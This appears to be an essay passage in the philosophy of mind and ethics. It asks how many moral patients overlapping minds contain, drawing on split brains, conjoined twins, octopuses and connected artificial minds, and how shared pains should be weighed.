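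In a note, Roelofs cautiously sides with the four-dimensionalists. Roelofs suggests that if personites exist, our moral intuitions developed through dealing with sequences of overlapping, psychologically continuous, person-like beings, and we should formulate those intuitions accordingly. Roelofs is inclined to disagree with Johnston's charge of bias, but does not pursue the matter because it raises complicated questions about survival over time. *Worm-theoretic Persistence and Temporal Predication* also defends four-dimensionalism. It accepts that a person's life contains more than one morally considerable being, but argues that ordinary ethical thinking can survive this.

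### Can morality be evidence about metaphysics?

All these objections infer what exists from what we ought to do. Cutter recognises that this can seem backwards. It would be silly to argue that recycling must help the environment because otherwise we would have no duty to recycle. We should find out what recycling does and then adjust our view of the duty. Perhaps we should likewise find out how many minds there are before deciding whom to treat first.

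Cutter agrees about recycling but denies that such reasoning is always illegitimate. He thinks philosophy largely consists of bringing all our beliefs into a coherent system, and that moral beliefs needn't always be the ones we give up. His example is the theory that nothing exists except masses of atoms that can't survive the loss of a single atom. On that theory, whoever made your promises last month no longer exists. Cutter thinks it can be reasonable to reject the theory partly because we are so sure that last month's promises still bind us.

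That seems right as a general point about method, since it would be strange if our most secure moral beliefs could never count when we choose between metaphysical theories. But the example helps Cutter less than he supposes. Someone who believed only in masses of atoms could say that a promise binds whichever later mass is suitably connected to the one that made it. Our certainty about promises would then count against the theory only if we were also certain that a promise can bind only something strictly identical to whatever made it.

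The same is true of the larger patient. If you think size is irrelevant only because you assume that each body contains one sufferer, then your moral belief depends on that assumption, like the duty to recycle, and can't be used to support it. If you are sure that size is irrelevant however many subjects there are, you have a reason to doubt that each subject should count separately if manyism is true. Moral intuition is evidence against many minds only when combined with Segal's conviction that each strictly distinct subject must count separately, and that conviction is less secure than the belief that a doctor shouldn't favour the larger patient.

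## How many moral patients an overlapping system contains

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Counting by almost-identity keeps the number of moral patients down when the candidates differ by a few atoms, but there may also be minds that overlap only in part. One hemisphere of your brain, for example, might have experiences of its own while also contributing to yours. It makes up about half of your brain and does about half of your thinking, so it isn't almost identical with you in either matter or function. This raises the question of whether a doctor should count it as a separate moral patient.

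### Two halves and a whole

Suppose a brain, A, has halves A1 and A2, all three are conscious, and A has every experience that either half has. (Roelofs thinks minds can overlap like this, but Mørch thinks they can't.) If a pain occurs in A1, then A1 and A feel it, but A2 doesn't.

Counting by strict identity gives two sufferers, A1 and A. Counting by almost-identity also gives two, since A is twice the size of A1. If we count pains instead of sufferers, there is only one. We could also count only subjects that don't overlap, but then we have to choose which ones, because overlap is not transitive. A1 overlaps A, and A overlaps A2, but A1 and A2 have no part in common. We can count either the halves or the whole. Both choices give one sufferer here, but if A2 also has a pain of its own, counting the halves gives two sufferers and counting the whole still gives one.

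| What we count | Pain in A1 only | A separate pain in each half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subjects in pain, by strict identity | 2 | 3 |
| Subjects in pain, by almost-identity | 2 | 3 |
| Subjects in pain, halves only | 1 | 2 |
| Subjects in pain, whole only | 1 | 1 |
| Pains | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the patient in the bed next to A's has one pain, as bad as A's, and no conscious halves. If A and A1 count as two sufferers, Hedonic Beneficence implies that the doctor should treat A first, because that would help more experiencers. This is hard to accept, since A's pain is no worse than the neighbour's. Segal, who insists on strict counting, could take this as another reason to deny that there are so many minds.

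Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, thinks cases of this kind undermine the utilitarian practice of adding up the welfare of separate individuals. He considers several repairs and finds none promising, so for now he counts the most salient subsystems at each salient level of organisation. If both the halves and the whole are salient, this method counts the extra sufferer again.

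### Does a shared pain count once?

Counting pains looks like the simplest solution. The philosopher Jeff Sebo leans towards it in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, a talk based on joint work with Roelofs. He imagines a single unit of pleasure that two minds can access. Both benefit, but he thinks we should probably count the pleasure only once in the total. He would also count any further pleasures that result from the sharing, such as each mind's delight at having the original pleasure.

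Cutter objects that this treats subjects as mere receptacles for valuable experiences. If one person is in intense pain, he asks, wouldn't it be worse to make a second person feel the very same pain? Suppose Ann has a toothache, and a technician can connect Bob's brain to hers so that he feels it too. If only the number of pains matters, and we leave aside any annoyance the toothache causes him, Bob has nothing to complain about. That is very hard to believe, since he was comfortable before and now has a toothache.

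The example is so convincing partly because Bob is otherwise quite separate from Ann. In a contrasting case, a surgeon reconnects two halves, A1 and A2, that an operation had separated. A1 has a toothache throughout, and once the halves are connected, a further subject, A, has it too. It would be odd to blame the surgeon for creating a second sufferer.

Roelofs and Sebo discuss this contrast in *Overlapping Minds and the Hedonic Calculus* (2024). It seems that we should count the value of a shared state twice if two subjects share very few mental states, but only once if they share very many. They suggest that both judgements can be right if the states that matter to welfare are holistic, so that the value of each depends partly on what accompanies it. For example, a shared toothache spoils two experiences if it interrupts Ann's lunch and Bob's concert, but only one if Ann and Bob share almost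 all their mental states, including the experience of lunch.

This is more believable than a flat rule that shared pains count once, but it leaves unclear exactly what to say about A and A1. A1's experience makes up half of A's. If A1 has a toothache while A2 enjoys some music, A experiences both, and the toothache may ruin the music for A. That might be a reason to count the pain as somewhat worse than it would be in A1 alone, though hardly as twice as bad.

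The idea that a shared pain counts once also appears in debates about fission, where one person divides into two, for example when surgeons transplant each brain hemisphere into a different body. On the cohabitation account, which Lewis defended, both resulting people already existed before the operation and shared a body. Javier-Castellanos (2021), in *Should the Number of Overlapping Experiencers Count?*, imagines that Manuel and Jimena have equally painful migraines, that Manuel will later undergo fission, and that you have one painkiller. Intuitively, you have no more reason to give it to one than to the other. But if two people live in Manuel's body, a dose given there relieves two people instead of one. A defender of cohabitation can reply that the two people share one migraine, so Manuel's body contains no more pain than Jimena's, but Javier-Castellanos argues that this reply fails.

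One way counting pains instead of subjects could fail is if two overlapping thinkers have two migraines rather than one. *The problem of too many mental tokens reconsidered*, published in *Synthese* in 2024, argues that overlapping thinkers have separate but exactly similar mental states, at least in fission cases. Cutter has a more general argument for multiplying experiences. Suppose that a pain is a complicated event in your brain, made up of many smaller events. Without the movement of one particle, there is a slightly smaller event that seems to qualify equally well as a pain. You would then have a huge number of pains whenever you have a headache, and counting pains would be no improvement on counting subjects.

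Roelofs replies in a note that we can count experiences as loosely as we count subjects. This works well for Cutter's smaller events, which overlap almost completely. It also helps with A and A1, although they differ greatly in size. Whatever happens in A when it has the toothache also happens in A1, so by the loose standard there is one pain even if there are two subjects.

The same reply works for the migraine. Before the fission, the two people in Manuel's body have their migraines through the same brain activity, so even if there are, strictly speaking, two migraines, they count as one, like Lewis's two roads where they merge. But if you could prevent an illness that would begin after the fission, it would make sense to help Manuel before Jimena, because there would then be two separate patients.

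None of this answers Cutter's question about making a second person feel the same pain. People who agree that Ann and Bob share one toothache can still disagree about whether it matters that Bob feels it.

### Conjoined twins and split brains

Krista and Tatiana Hogan partly resemble Ann and Bob. They are conjoined twins whose brains are connected at the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Sebo says that they report seeing through each other's eyes and thinking each other's thoughts, and that they can switch between joint and individual control of some limbs. They also have different personalities.

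These reports don't establish that the twins share token experiences. When Krista describes what Tatiana is looking at, both of them may be having a single visual experience, or signals crossing the bridge may be producing a second one in Krista. She could give the same description either way. One reason to think they do share experiences is that brains process particular contents in particular places. If only Tatiana's brain does the processing responsible for a sight, the experience probably occurs there too, and Krista has it because she is connected to that brain.

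The twins are two moral patients, whatever the truth about their experiences. As far as Roelofs knows, the brains of actual conjoined twins overlap only slightly, if at all, even where nerve tissue links them. Krista and Tatiana therefore count as two under almost-identity, and their family and doctors surely count them as two as well. If a pinprick to Tatiana's hand hurts both girls, that seems worse than if it hurts only Tatiana, even if they literally share the pain. So the case supports Cutter's judgement, at least for minds that are mostly separate.

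The minds in split-brain patients are harder to count. Surgeons cut these patients' corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the hemispheres, to treat severe epilepsy. In experiments, a patient may feel one thing with the left hand and see another on the right without experiencing the two together. If a siren then goes off, the patient seems to experience the sound together with the touch, and also together with the sight, but still not the touch and the sight together. This could be one mind whose experiences are not all unified, or two minds that both hear the siren.

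Elizabeth Schechter argues that there are two subjects, because the patient can't use certain experiences together in speech and reasoning. Joe Gottlieb, who reviewed the evidence for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, considers this inference highly contentious, because experiences might occur together even if the patient can't report them together. Some philosophers also think a second subject exists only under experimental conditions, in which case it would seldom affect how we should treat these patients. Gottlieb puts the probability that there is more than one subject at 10% at most.

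If a split-brain patient contains two subjects, putting the patient in an ice bath might be worse than doing the same to someone whose brain is intact. Bob Fischer, who led Rethink Priorities' research on comparing the welfare of different species, holds that each subject would have nearly the same capacity for suffering as the original person. If each has 0.99 of that capacity, the ice bath is 1.98 times as bad as usual. The opposing view is that experiences can differ in size as well as intensity. Two aching arms are worse than one, even if neither ache is sharper than the other. On this view, each subject feels the cold on only half of the body, so its suffering is about half as large, and the two together suffer about as much as one ordinary person. The total might be 0.99 times an ordinary person's suffering if a few sophisticated kinds of discomfort need both hemispheres.

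The lower figure is much more plausible for an ice bath, since cutting the corpus callosum doesn't make more skin cold. But some suffering may not be divisible by area. If both subjects learned that a friend had died, each might feel the whole of the grief rather than half of it.

Octopuses raise a similar question because they have a central brain and many neurons in each of their eight arms. Gottlieb gives a 2.5% probability to the hypothesis that an octopus normally contains up to nine subjects capable of welfare, and 3.5% to the hypothesis that it does so only in rare conditions, such as after amputation. An amputated arm flinches from a pin, but the legs of people with complete spinal cord injuries also withdraw from things those people can't feel. In an intact octopus, the central brain processes signals of injury from the arms. Gottlieb concludes that an octopus may feel pain in its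 arm without the arm itself feeling any.

Even low probabilities matter when we estimate the expected number of sufferers. A 2.5% chance of nine subjects instead of one raises the expected number from 1 to 1.2. The effect could be much larger if brains contain many conscious subsystems whose experiences never reach the person who speaks. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's has about 220 million. If the number of subsystems were proportional to the number of neurons, a human would contain about 400 for every one in a chicken. Someone who gave this a 4% chance, and otherwise counted one subject per brain, would expect a human to contain about 17 times as many subjects as a chicken.

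Even if a human brain contains many overlapping minds, it doesn't follow that we should favour humans over other animals. If small groups of neurons have minds, insects probably do too, and there are quadrillions of ants. There is also reason to doubt that many such groups have minds. On most functionalist views, a mental state depends on its relations to perception, behaviour and other mental states, and few groups of neurons inside a brain are likely to have the right relations.

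### When there is no whole number

The options so far have been one subject, two, nine or several hundred. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, argue that the number of subjects need not be a determinate whole number. They define a subject as a bundle of experiences that are unified with one another and don't belong to a larger unified bundle.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine two alien brains that share a little tissue. Each alien has a million experiences of its own, and they share one more, the faint sound of a distant motor, so there are plausibly two subjects. In a second case, a million experiences are shared and only two are not, a green dot on the left and a red dot on the right. The experience of each dot is unified with every experience except that of the other dot. This is plausibly one subject with a slight disunity. If the first pair of brains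 slowly fused until they were like the second, a sudden jump from two subjects to one would be hard to believe. Schwitzgebel and Nelson therefore think that in the middle there would be neither determinately one subject nor determinately two.

Many people will object that they can't imagine what it would be like to be something in between. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine this is incoherent, because it would require bringing together experiences that are not fully unified in a single, unified act of imagination. We also can't imagine Ann's lunch and a stranger's concert as one experience, but nobody infers that either is impossible.

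On Roelofs's permissive account, the number of conscious subjects is never indeterminate, because all the subjects it allows were there before the brains fused. But as Schwitzgebel and Nelson note, Roelofs agrees that there is no precise moment when two *intelligent* subjects become one. If intelligence affects what we owe a subject, such as whether we need its consent, then this indeterminacy still matters ethically.

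Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe a conscious AI made of an orbiting computer and 200 robots, which could be one subject if the parts are tightly connected and 201 if they are not. Calling an intermediate case "101 subjects" would make it sound too much like 101 ordinary people. Sebo thinks that artificial minds, if they become conscious, could be connected on a much greater scale than the Hogan twins. Some might put experiences directly into each other's memories, and others might share experiences or contain one another. He expects that we would then have to stop treating the individual person as the default unit of moral analysis, much as scholars of international politics stopped looking only at nation states. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adds a more basic difficulty. The same hardware or software can serve many roles, so it can be hard to tell where one moral patient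 ends and another begins.

An indeterminate number of subjects would be awkward for Hedonic Beneficence, but we could still decide how much a shared pain matters. Suppose two minds have *n* experiences each and share *s* of them. We could weight a shared pain 2 − *s*/*n* times as much as an unshared one. The weight would be almost 2 for the aliens who share only the sound of a motor, 1.5 if they shared half their experiences, and just over 1 if they differed only by a coloured dot. This formula is invented, and there is no special reason for it to be linear. But it fits the judgements about both extremes, and a doctor who used something like it wouldn't need to know at which connection two patients became one.

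Besides weighing pains, we sometimes need to count patients to know whose agreement to ask for. Sebo thinks that minds with separate values and intentions owe each other respect however closely they are connected. He compares them to a person whose day-self wants to stay sober and whose night-self will want to drink. On his view, the day-self should look for a compromise first and use force only as a last resort. If he is right, two minds might share a pain that counts only once and still each have a say in what a doctor does about it.
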